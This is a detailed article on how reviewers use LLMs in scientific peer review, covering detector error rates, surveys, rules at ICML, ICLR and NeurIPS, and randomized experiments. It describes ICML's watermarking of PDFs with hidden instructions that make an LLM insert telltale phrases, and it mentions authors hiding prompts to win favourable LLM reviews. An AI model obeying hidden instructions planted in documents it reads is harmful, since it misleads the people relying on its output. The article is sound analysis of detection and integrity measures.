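If reviewers used AI to polish 30% of reviews and to expand none from notes, false positives make up 0.031 × 0.30, or 0.93%, of all reviews. Subtracting this from 21% and dividing by 0.983, to allow for the AI reviews that Pangram missed, gives 20.4%, which is close to the original 21%.

The same error matters much more to the people it affects. An error rate of 0.93% across 75,800 reviews means about 700 mistakes. If they fell at random, they would affect nearly 700 different reviewers, each of whom had only polished their own work. About one in 23 flags would be a false accusation.

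Requiring two detectors to agree reduces this risk. If the errors of Pangram and GPTZero were independent, both would wrongly flag only about 0.1% of polished reviews, or 24 in this example. Their errors probably overlap, though, because both react to similar features of the text. The ICLR organisers also used two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, but they published no count. ICML 2026 looked for firmer evidence than style by watermarking the papers' PDFs with a hidden instruction to LLMs.

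Expanded notes have a far larger effect on the total, because Pangram labels almost all of them "AI". With 30% of reviews still polished, the equation gives:

| Reviews expanded from notes | Reviews written by AI without human input |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.4% |
| 5% | 15.7% |
| 10% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 1.6% |

The 21% is compatible with every row. If reviewers had polished carelessly, so that Pangram flagged 20% of polished reviews instead of 3.1%, the top figure would also fall, from 20.4% to about 15%. Humanizers would raise it, since some AI reviews would not be flagged. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's commentary on the count, notes that some reviews that looked clearly AI-generated went unflagged.

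These corrections are rough. Saha and colleagues tested Pangram 3.0, which uses three labels, while the ICLR count came from an early version of EditLens, which used five. EditLens may have labeled some expanded notes "heavily edited", which would leave them out of the 21%. Real notes may also be shorter than the 163 words in the test, which would leave more of the writing to the LLM.

The 21% figure is probably close to the true share of reviews whose text is largely AI-written, because an LLM also wrote most of the words in reviews expanded from a reviewer's own points. It is a poor estimate of how many reviewers left the judgement to an LLM, which is the greater concern for anyone relying on peer review. A reviewer who read the paper closely and typed four good objections into ChatGPT can get the same label as one who never opened the paper.

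Emi argues that reviewers relied on LLMs to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews. If LLMs had only reworded reviewers' opinions, AI-generated and human reviews should have given the same average score, but the AI-generated ones scored papers higher. This is suggestive, but reviewers who rely on LLMs may already be more lenient, or may be reviewing different papers. The commentary adds that earlier analyses found that AI-generated reviews were harsher.

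### What reviewers report

Surveys can cover what the reviewer did before the LLM wrote anything, which detectors miss. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. Its announcement, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. The publisher's guide for early-career researchers, *AI in peer review* (2025), describes the same 53% as having "tried" AI in peer review, so the figure probably includes people who did so only once or twice.

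NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a summary by an American standards body for publishing, lists the tasks for which reviewers most often used AI. These were writing the report (59%), summarising the paper (29%) and flagging possible misconduct (28%). The 59% must be a share of the reviewers who used AI, since only 53% of all reviewers used it. On that reading, about 31% of all reviewers had help from AI with writing their reports. Only about 19% used AI to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument.

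"Report writing" unfortunately covers everything from correcting a sentence to generating the whole review. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a survey of physical scientists, asked about these uses separately. Of 348 respondents, 113 (32%) had used AI in reviewing, and they could choose several answers:

| Use of AI in reviewing | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Improving the flow and grammar of a finished review | 73 |
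| Digesting or summarising the article | 46 |
| Translating a review into English | 30 |
| Turning a simple review or list of points into a longer one | 15 |
| Uploading part of an article and asking for a review | 6 |
| Uploading a full article and asking for a review | 6 |

More than twice as many people had used AI to expand their own notes (15) as had asked it to review a full article (6). If ICLR reviews divided in the same ratio, the equation above would put those written without human input at only about 6%. This is not a serious estimate for ICLR, because the counts are tiny, come from another field, and show whether someone has ever done something, not how often. But they do suggest that expanded notes are too common to ignore when interpreting a detector's count.

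People may also hide uses that they expect others to condemn. In the same survey, 57% of respondents said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on their manuscript. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that 22.5% of ICML 2026 respondents under a complete ban on LLMs admitted in an anonymous survey to breaking the rules. Such figures are best read as minimums for the people who answered, and those who didn't answer may use AI more or less.

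Authors can't reliably identify AI use in the reviews they receive. In the IOP survey, 42% were confident they could identify AI-written or AI-assisted reports on their own papers, but Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which people distinguished AI text from human text barely better than chance.

### Journals and other fields

ICLR may not be typical of science. AI researchers had more exposure to LLMs than most scientists when ChatGPT appeared, and their conferences put many reviewers under the same deadline. Liang and colleagues also examined reviews from 15 Nature Portfolio journals, in fields such as medicine, biology and chemistry, and found no significant rise in AI text after ChatGPT's release. But that result covers the first year or so, when LLMs were weaker and less familiar.

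By 2025 the use of AI in reviewing had spread further. IOP Publishing compares its figure of 32% with a 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which 12% of researchers said they used AI to help with reviewing. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so the gap doesn't measure one year's growth. Use varies by region and experience. In the Frontiers survey, 77% of reviewers in China used AI, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. The figure was 61% for reviewers with up to five years' experience and 45% for those with more than 15.

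These regional differences also affect detection. Polishing and translation are most useful to people who work in a second language, so a detector that mistook polished or translated reviews for AI-written ones would wrongly flag these people more often, even if it never flagged a review written without AI.

The count for ICLR 2026 appeared in November 2025, soon after the conference released its reviews. If the 2027 conference keeps a similar calendar, Pangram could repeat the count in late 2026. To show a real change, it would have to run the same version of its detector on both years' reviews, because an updated version could give a different share even if reviewers' use of AI had not changed.

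## Rules on AI use and how they are enforced

Almost every rule on AI in peer review forbids reviewers from submitting an LLM's judgement as their own. The rules differ on smaller kinds of help, such as having an LLM explain a method or correct the English of a finished review. Organisers also differ in what they accept as proof of a violation. Rules that allow polishing are especially hard to enforce, because detectors wrongly label some polished reviews as AI-written and can't show whose opinions a review contains.

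### What reviewers may do

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, banned LLMs from grant review in 2023. Under its notice, quoted in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), reviewers may not use generative AI to analyse an application or write a critique of it. The journal *Science* also has a full ban, and ICML had one in 2025.

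Other journals let reviewers use an LLM on their own comments but not on the manuscript. In *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*, Hoch (2025), head of publication ethics at PLOS, writes that the publishers PLOS and Wiley let reviewers translate or edit their comments with AI. Publishers may have changed their rules since this overview appeared in September 2025.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* for the 2027 conference permits limited AI help but requires disclosure. A reviewer who has an LLM generate or edit any part of a review must also submit the assessment they wrote themselves and everything they typed into the LLM. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs can compare it with the final review. If the original assessment and final review differ substantially, or if AI wrote the original assessment, ICLR treats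 the review as a misrepresentation and can desk-reject all the reviewer's own papers. The policy also suggests that reviewers skip the LLM and submit their unedited text.

In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers not to share submissions with any LLM. For 2026, it provides an LLM through OpenReview, the website it uses for reviewing, and forbids all others (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers may use the LLM on only some of their papers because the conference is running an experiment. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns the participating reviewer to work without an LLM, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance.

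ICML 2026 had a conservative policy that banned LLMs and a permissive one that allowed limited use. The table compares them with the other rules.

| Rule | May an LLM read the paper? | May an LLM edit the review? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, *Science* | No | No |
| ICML 2026, conservative | No | No, apart from ordinary spelling and grammar checkers |
| PLOS, Wiley | No | Yes |
| ICML 2026, permissive | Yes, if the tool protects privacy | Yes |
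| NeurIPS 2026 | Only the conference's LLM, on some papers | Only the conference's LLM, on some papers |
| ICLR 2027 | The policy doesn't say | Yes, if the reviewer also submits the original text |

### The reasons for the rules

Confidentiality is the most common reason for restricting reviewers' use of LLMs. Authors send unpublished work to a journal or funder on the understanding that only a few people will see it, and a reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot gives it to a company that may store it or train on it. This argument applies only to tools that send the work to someone else, so it doesn't rule out an LLM that runs on the reviewer's own computer.

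Hoch uses the same distinction to explain why journals that forbid reviewers to use AI are exploring their own uses of it. A journal can run its own tools in a controlled environment where the manuscript doesn't become training data. Under ICML's permissive policy, reviewers must instead choose a tool that limits how long it keeps data and doesn't train on it. ICML's organisers admit that they can't realistically enforce this condition.

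Another reason is that ICML holds reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews under both policies and can discipline them for invented content. On its own, this principle would let a reviewer submit a review written by an LLM if they had checked every statement. ICML forbids that because it also wants a person to make the judgement. Its permissive policy therefore doesn't let reviewers ask an LLM for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or even a summary.

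ICML suggests a workflow that stays within these limits. The reviewer reads the paper and may ask the LLM about unfamiliar mathematics or related work. They then write the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgement with its three main reasons, and the questions for the authors without using the LLM. After that, they return to the LLM to polish the review. In the anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 36.5% of reviewers under this policy reported at least one use that it forbids.

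Author consent is a separate matter from confidentiality. Some authors don't want an LLM to process their work at all, however secure the tool.

### ICML's choice between two policies

ICML's organisers explain the two policies in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) had surveyed people who reviewed for the 2025 conference and found them divided. About 40% strongly preferred a ban when reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. About half would require a ban for reviews of their own papers. About 70% said they were likely to polish reviews with an LLM, and about 40% said that a ban on help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. Either rule alone would therefore have alienated many volunteers.

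Under the final design, authors could require that their paper be reviewed under the conservative policy, which banned LLMs, or allow either policy. Reviewers stated a preference, and ICML assigned each of them one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Papers that required the ban went only to reviewers under the ban. To ensure that there were enough of these reviewers, ICML required any reviewer who was an author of such a paper to be willing to follow the ban too.

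People were much less strict in their actual choices than the survey suggested. Authors required the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited use and 49.9% accepted either. The survey question on preferences went to 500 people, and 74 answered. Its 40% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is too small for chance alone to explain the gap from 16.2%. People with strong objections to LLMs were probably more likely to answer, although the survey also worded its options differently.

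The ban still covered most of the reviewing, about 53,000 of 90,822 reviews, because ICML assigned it to many reviewers who would accept either policy. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, stress that nobody who strongly preferred limited use had to work under the ban. This makes violations harder to excuse than under a rule that applies to everyone. However, according to Kim and colleagues, 486 reviewers whom area chairs invited late had no choice but to follow the ban.

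### How ICML watermarked the papers

A ban on all LLM use is easier to enforce than a limit, because any sign that an LLM read the paper is evidence of a violation. ICML looked for such signs by watermarking PDFs with a hidden instruction that leads an LLM to include telltale phrases in its review.

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then put an instruction in the PDF, visible to an LLM but not to someone reading the page, to include both phrases in the review. Software searched each review for its paper's two phrases, and a person checked every match to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had noticed the instruction and was mentioning it.

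Rao and colleagues, including ICML's scientific integrity chair, Nihar Shah, developed the method. They tested several kinds of watermark on papers submitted to ICLR 2024. In the best setting, a made-up citation appeared in 98.6% of LLM-written reviews. More than 94% of watermarked reviews kept the mark after another LLM paraphrased them. The method also worked on grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation, with success rates of up to 89%. ICML ran its own tests shortly before the submission deadline and found success rates above 80% for most of the LLMs it tried.

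The organisers choose the watermark's phrases at random, independently of the reviewer, so an unusual writing style doesn't cause someone to be falsely flagged repeatedly. A detector, by contrast, may falsely flag every review by a person whose style resembles an LLM's. The random choice also lets the organisers calculate the risk of a false flag without assuming anything about how people write.

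### The chance of a false match

Suppose a person writes a review that happens to contain eight phrases from the dictionary. The number eight is only an illustration. Eight phrases form 28 pairs, and the whole dictionary forms about 14.4 billion. The chance that the paper's random pair is among the 28 is:

(8 × 7 / 2) / (170,000 × 169,999 / 2) = 28 / 14,449,915,000 ≈ 0.0000000019

This is about 2 in a billion. If all 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight dictionary phrases, the chance of even one false match would be at most:

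53,000 × 0.0000000019 ≈ 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000, the same figure the organisers published for the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban.

Rao and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. They count how many of the possible watermarks each human review contains, add up the counts, and divide by the number of possible watermarks. Their paper uses one phrase or citation per paper, but the proof also covers ICML's method if each pair of phrases counts as one watermark. If every review contained eight of the phrases, each would contain 28 pairs, for a total of about 1.48 million across 53,000 reviews. Dividing that by the 14.4 billion possible pairs again gives about 0.0001. If ICML used the same bound, its published figure works out to an average of about 27 pairs per review, so eight phrases is a realistic example.

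The second phrase makes false matches much rarer. With only one phrase per paper, each review in the example would have an 8 in 170,000 chance of a false match, so ICML could expect two or three among 53,000 reviews. With two phrases, it could expect one false match in 10,000 conferences of that size.

The risk rises quickly in reviews that contain many dictionary phrases. A review with 80 phrases has 3,160 pairs of phrases, 113 times as many as a review with eight. Rao and colleagues' procedure can therefore exclude such reviews, or very common phrases, before anyone looks up which phrases belong to which paper.

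The calculation covers only coincidental matches, not those from reviewers who saw the hidden instruction and repeated its phrases, so the organisers also checked each match by hand. A true match doesn't show how the reviewer used the LLM. Someone who wrote a careful review, then gave an LLM the paper and the draft to improve the wording, could have submitted both phrases without realising it. That would still break a complete ban on LLM use. The organisers say that a match shows only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point, and that they make no judgement about intentions or the quality of the review.

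### What ICML found and whom it punished

The organisers published the results in March 2026. They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers among the reviews under the ban, and deleted those reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had matches in more than half of their reviews. The organisers deleted all of these reviewers' reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers for which they were the designated reviewer, about 2% of submissions. In an early version of the post, Agarwal and colleagues described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers. They corrected this on 26 March, explaining that the other 108 had no active submission that depended on their reviewing.

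The penalty also affected co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague wrote reviews. If the 497 papers were of typical quality, ICML would otherwise have accepted about 130 of them. Other authors lost reviews of their papers, and area chairs had to look for replacements. But deleting a review does almost no harm to the person who submitted it, so it would be a weak deterrent without a further penalty.

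The organisers consider the watermark easy to circumvent, especially since people knew about it for almost the entire review period. They expected it to catch only some of the most careless violations. It detected LLM use in 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered the survey admitted using an LLM. These figures can be roughly compared by converting the first from reviews to reviewers. At the average load of 5.2 reviews each, about 10,000 people reviewed under the ban, so the 506 reviewers caught were about 5% of them. The survey excluded the reviewers ICML had caught. Adding them back suggests that the watermark found about one in five of the reviewers who broke the ban, or fewer if some respondents hid their use.

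The same test matched 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. ICML took no action, because those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM and have it polish their text. Some of them may have let the LLM write the whole review, which the policy forbids, but the two phrases can't prove it. The watermark is therefore evidence of a violation only where reviewers may not give the paper to an LLM at all.

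The lower rate under the ban suggests that it discouraged some use, though reviewers who dislike LLMs were also more likely to choose the ban. Kim and colleagues assigned some reviewers to a policy at random and found that the policy had almost no effect on the papers' scores or acceptance.

### The dispute over hidden prompts at NeurIPS

NeurIPS adopted the method for its 2026 conference, after Shah shared it with the organisers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers found the instructions and complained on social media. (It also says that NeurIPS lets reviewers use chatbots for background research, but the conference handbook is stricter and allows only the LLM that NeurIPS provides, on the papers for which it permits one.)

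Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. The trap also nearly harmed an innocent author. Some authors hide instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from LLMs, which NeurIPS forbids, so when Auer found a hidden instruction in a paper, he assumed that its authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding a similar instruction in a second paper and reading a discussion online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without noticing.

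NeurIPS could have reduced this practical fault by telling all reviewers in advance that it might watermark papers. Instead, its committee replied individually to reviewers who reported the instructions and told them not to penalise the paper. That doesn't help an author whose reviewer lowered the score without reporting anything. The committee told The Transmitter that discussing the instructions in detail would make them less effective. But ICML still found 795 violations, even though its watermark was public for most of the review period.

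Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a poor mechanism that does not address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the most visible part of a failing system. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the version of her own paper that NeurIPS had prepared for reviewers.

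If the telltale phrases were also the same in every paper, ICML's false-positive calculation would not apply, because it depends on a separate random draw for each paper. The examples in The Transmitter are stock phrases that a person might well write in a review. NeurIPS may have combined them with other evidence or drawn different ones for different papers, but without a published account, an accused reviewer can't judge how strong the evidence is. The Transmitter doesn't report how many violations there were at NeurIPS.

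Shah replies that hidden prompts are workable, since ICML used them to identify hundreds of reviewers who were breaking its rules. He also says that researchers overwhelmingly supported ICML's action because they were tired of colleagues who copied and pasted AI reviews. Shah helped to develop the method and led its use at ICML, so his impression of the response isn't independent. His claim about the violations is better supported, because the test has a very low published error rate.

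Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a broader objection in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay about ICML. He thinks it absurd that the organisers based their policies on a survey that 74 people answered, ran a sting operation to enforce them, and checked about 800 reviews by hand, all to protect a process he considers already meaningless. Small committees once met in person to discuss every paper, but Recht argues that large conferences keep adding rules, which makes reviewing more mechanical and so easier to hand to an LLM.

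Recht is right that the survey was weak, as the later choices of authors and reviewers showed. But ICML let people choose rather than imposing the survey's result, and it punished only those who had agreed to a ban and then broken it. Recht's description of accepted papers as a random subset is also too strong, because the two committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment agreed more often than they would have by chance. The objection about mechanical reviewing is harder to answer. A watermark can deter reviewers from pasting in an LLM's text, but it doesn't give them more time to read the paper or more interest in reading it.

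### ICLR's search for faults instead of AI use

In November 2025, as authors and outside analysts complained about AI-generated reviews, ICLR announced that it would use AI detectors only to decide which papers and reviews area chairs should examine. It would punish someone only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a violation. ICLR's rules for the 2026 conference allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, so showing that an LLM had written part of a review did not prove a violation.

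Evidence against a review could be false claims, misrepresentations of the paper or references that don't exist. ICLR asked authors who had received such reviews to send the evidence to the area chairs confidentially. It could desk-reject the offending reviewers' own papers. ICLR applied a similar standard to authors, with desk rejection for papers that contained invented references or used an LLM extensively without disclosing it.

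This protects reviewers who only used AI to polish their work, because a polished review doesn't normally contain invented references. It also covers careless reviews written without AI, which harm authors just as much.

Examining suspected AI reviews takes area chairs' time. Pangram labelled 15,899 ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated. At ten minutes each, examining them all would take about 2,650 hours. ICLR told area chairs only about reviews that two detectors had flagged, so they would have fewer to examine. A plausible AI review without obvious mistakes would still pass, even if the person who submitted it had never opened the paper.

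The 2027 rule is meant to close this gap. The reviewer's original assessment lets program chairs see whether an LLM reworded four objections or supplied them. But a dishonest reviewer can have an LLM write the original too, or disclose nothing. So the rule will mainly help honest reviewers show that the judgement was theirs.

### Position papers that NeurIPS rejected

NeurIPS relied much more heavily on a detector in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new results. This case concerns authors, not reviewers. In the main track, authors may use any tool for writing as long as they take responsibility for the content. In the position-paper track, authors had to write the paper substantially themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. They also had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule.

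The track's chairs give their reasons in a NeurIPS blog post. They argue that AI-generated text can read smoothly but differ from what the authors meant, and that reviewers then have to check it. A reader can't tell whether an author has verified every line.

The chairs used Pangram, which divides a paper into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-generated text. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram flags. At the usual passage length of about 250 to 350 words, 273 of 969 papers (28.2%) scored 100%. In the same track a year earlier, 8.2% of papers did. None of the 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, all written before ChatGPT's release, scored 100%.

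A long passage can trigger a flag even if an LLM wrote only part of it, so the chairs repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 100% fell to about 2%. They based their decisions on this more cautious version and on other evidence:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected paper or had submitted several papers alone | 79 | Rejected |
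| 50% or more | Authors said they had not used AI or left out the declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to under 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless authors supplied evidence |

The first three groups make up the 178 papers (18.4% of submissions) that the chairs rejected without a normal right of appeal.

The chairs tested whether permitted uses might produce high scores by having GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite ten 100-word passages from the 2022 papers in 12 ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, such as proofreading and light copy-editing, but did flag the clearly forbidden ones. The test is small, so even if Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of passages after some permitted kind of editing, it would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of ten.

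However, an honest author's paper would reach a score of 90% only if almost every passage were falsely flagged. This would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent, but they may not be, because an author often uses the same LLM and instructions throughout a paper. The evidence is still strong for the highest scores, though much less exact than ICML's calculation for its watermark. It is weakest for the 22 papers with scores as low as 50%, where the case also depends on what the authors declared.

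The 123 authors or groups who could appeal had until 15 June 2026 to show that their AI use had complied. NeurIPS asked them for a version history with the paper before AI editing, the paper after the heaviest AI editing, and the final submission. Appellants also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The NeurIPS post predates the deadline and contains no appeal results.

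This put the burden of proof on the authors. The chairs defend the choice by arguing that the research community shouldn't have to spend effort on finer distinctions between responsible and irresponsible use. But the track's published AI policy had asked for a declaration, not a record of drafts. An author who had followed the policy but saved each draft over the last might have had no way to prove it. The chairs expect such records to become normal, and authors who know about the requirement before they start writing could easily meet it.

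## What human reviewers do when they have AI help

Rules that let reviewers use an LLM rely on the reviewers to check its output and take responsibility for the result. Detectors and watermarks can't show whether reviewers did so. Researchers have therefore begun experiments that randomly assign some people to get AI help, or permission to use it, and others to work without it.

Experiments with AI help for conference reviewers have found small effects on reviews and almost none on decisions. But in a study of a related task, checking published social science for errors, teams that used ChatGPT found fewer than half as many serious errors as teams that worked without AI.

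### The randomized experiment at ICML 2026

Kim and colleagues ran two randomized comparisons during ICML 2026 reviewing. Each compared the conference's ban on LLMs with its permissive policy, which allowed using LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review.

In one comparison, the researchers tested whether the policy changes what happens to a paper. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and switched a random 10% to the ban, leaving 1,686 switched papers to compare with 15,191 under the permissive policy. Only reviewers under the ban could review the switched papers. Papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who were free to use an LLM, and these reviewers wrote about 60% of the reviews for that group, judging by the conference's rounded totals.

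The other comparison tests whether the policy changes what reviewers write. It involved 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use. The researchers randomly placed 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Because 940 papers had reviews from both groups, the researchers could compare reviews of the same work.

| Outcome | Papers switched to the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Paired reviews: permissive minus ban |
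|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not compared |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The policy had almost no effect on scores, confidence or acceptance rates. But the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed that similar acceptance rates don't mean the same papers would be accepted.

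Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and in the paper-level comparison they got slightly better quality ratings from area chairs. The area chairs scored reviews from 0 to 6, and the researchers rescaled the scores to remove differences between generous and harsh chairs.

The gain in quality was 0.08 points, and part of it may be due to longer reviews. An extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher, so the extra 250 characters would account for about 0.05 points. When the researchers adjusted for length directly, the gain fell to 0.04 points. They also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding useful information.

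The paired reviews showed no gain in quality, but only 560 of those papers had ratings for both groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.10, so the result is compatible with a gain of 0.08 as well as with none.

### Why this measures the policy and not AI use

ICML could assign a policy but couldn't make reviewers follow it. Some reviewers under the ban used an LLM anyway, and some under the permissive policy chose not to. If the policy affects reviews only by changing how many people use an LLM, then:

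effect of the policy = effect of LLM use × difference in LLM use between the groups

A small effect of the policy could therefore mean that LLM use hardly matters, or that the two groups used LLMs to a similar extent. Kim and colleagues estimated the difference in use in two ways. They ran an anonymous survey after the conference, and they used the AI-text detector Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomized group, counting every review that it didn't label human-written. The last column below applies the formula to the 199 extra characters in the paired reviews.

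| Estimate of LLM use | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy | Difference | Implied effect of LLM use on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points | about 290 characters |
| Pangram | 51.8% | 64.6% | 13 points | about 1,550 characters |

An LLM might therefore lengthen a review by less than a tenth or by more than a third. The survey probably overstates the difference between the randomized groups, because it also covers reviewers who chose their policy. Pangram also makes errors, especially with polished text.

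The effect on scores is similarly uncertain. With Pangram's figures for the paper-level comparison, the data are consistent with LLM use raising scores by up to about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale, which could matter for a borderline paper. Kim and colleagues are right that reviewers responded to the policies, so the near-zero effects can't come only from people ignoring them, but the response may have been weak.

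The experiment also provides little evidence about reviewers who let an LLM judge the paper, since both policies forbade that. The randomized reviewers had all agreed to follow either policy, so people with strong views for or against LLMs are missing. The quality measure is an area chair's impression, and nobody checked whether the reviews' criticisms were correct. Kim and colleagues warn that LLM text may look better without being more accurate or useful.

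### How many reviewers broke the rules

The survey ran from 5 to 19 July 2026 and drew 1,486 valid responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers. About half of the reviewers (50.5%) had used an LLM. Under the ban, 165 of 732 (22.5%) admitted using one. Under the permissive policy, 155 of 425 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy forbade.

Respondents were unusually good reviewers, as 41% had a Gold award, which ICML gives to 25% of its reviewers. When Kim and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, the rates barely changed, to 23.3% and 35.9%. Another 124 reviewers weren't sure which policy they had been under, even though the review website had shown it beside every paper. Some may have forgotten after two months, and others may not have wanted to say.

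There are now three measures of LLM use under the ban, and they differ enormously:

| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews |
| Survey | Reviewers who admitted using an LLM | 22.5% of 732 reviewers |
| Pangram | Reviews not labelled human-written | about 48% of a weighted sample |

The watermark gives the most certain evidence about a single review, but it misses reviewers who pasted only their own draft into an AI tool for polishing. The survey covers all kinds of AI use but depends on honest answers, and the penalties ICML had already imposed may have discouraged offenders from responding.

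Pangram's figure could be too high because it includes reviews labelled "Mixed", some of which may have been edited only with the ordinary spelling and grammar checkers that the ban allowed. But these checkers can't explain most of the figure, since Pangram labelled few Grammarly-edited reviews "Mixed" when Saha and colleagues tested it. Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram classed 41% of the sampled reviews as something other than human-written.

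LLM use under the ban was probably higher than the 22.5% that reviewers admitted. If Pangram is roughly accurate, the watermark detected only about one in 30 of the reviews written with LLM help.

Reviewers who broke the permissive policy usually did so by letting the LLM help with the judgement. Among reviewers under that policy, 24.2% had used one to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Many others used LLMs in ways the policy didn't mention. For example, 40.7% had asked an LLM to check technical correctness, and 22.8% had it expand their notes into full text.

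These uses are hard to separate in practice. A reviewer who asks whether a proof is correct may also get a list of weaknesses, which they can't forget. Respondents who admitted doubtful uses often said they hadn't known where the limit was. Some argued that any permitted use will spread, so only a complete ban is defensible. Others thought that unenforceable rules mainly punish honest reviewers, and that conferences should judge the quality of the review instead.

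### Whether reviewers check what an LLM tells them

Of 656 reviewers who had used an LLM and answered the question, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully". Of 654 who answered, 82.6% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews, and half of these would stand behind the minor details too.

The remaining 17.4%, or about 114 people, had submitted reviews containing substantive claims they wouldn't fully defend. Only people who had used an LLM were asked this question, so the survey can't show whether those who worked without one would have been more confident in their claims.

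Among LLM users, 76.3% said the LLM had reduced the time they spent, while 12.5% said it had increased it. Reviewers can save time and still check the output carefully. An LLM that explains an unfamiliar method may save an hour, and the reviewer can spend part of that hour checking the explanation. But someone who uses an LLM to avoid reading the paper can't check the output, however carefully they read that output. Several people who didn't use LLMs gave the effort of checking as a reason. One area chair thought checking would take about as long as doing the work unaided.

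The survey answers about quality are also hard to trust. Among reviewers who had used an LLM, 76.2% believed it had improved their reviews, 3.4% thought it had made them worse, and 57.2% felt more confident in their evaluations. In the experiment, however, the policy had little or no effect on quality ratings, and reviewers who could use an LLM reported the same confidence on the review form as those who couldn't. If LLM use differed between the groups as much as the survey suggests, a real gain in confidence should have shown up in the experiment. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which people overestimated the benefits of AI help.

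Responsibility depends partly on whether reviewers feel that the review is theirs. Among LLM users, 68.6% reported no change in their sense of ownership, 20.3% felt more and 11.1% felt less. In written answers, some respondents said that the LLM's output had influenced their judgement, or that they didn't feel they completely owned the review. One thought that an LLM may sometimes have led them to change their final judgement. These are only a few comments, but they show why a promise to check the output doesn't solve the problem. A reviewer can verify every sentence and still reach a different verdict because they read the LLM's output before forming their own view.

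The area chair, who should notice a weak review, may also be using an LLM. Of the 72 area chairs who described how they used one, 45.8% had it combine the views from different reviews. ICML had given area chairs no specific guidance on this.

### An LLM that comments on finished drafts

At ICLR 2025, reviewers wrote their reviews first, and an LLM then suggested improvements. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that covered all 44,831 reviews of the papers that had passed the initial checks.

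Researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews would get comments from an LLM. The system posted its comments an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and only that reviewer and the program chairs could see them. It checked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers knew that the comments came from an LLM and could ignore them.

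Five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced each set of comments. Two read the paper and the review and proposed comments separately. A third merged the two lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Four automated tests then checked the result, including one that rejected comments that only repeated what the reviewer had written. If the comments failed, the system tried once more before giving up. The process took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review.

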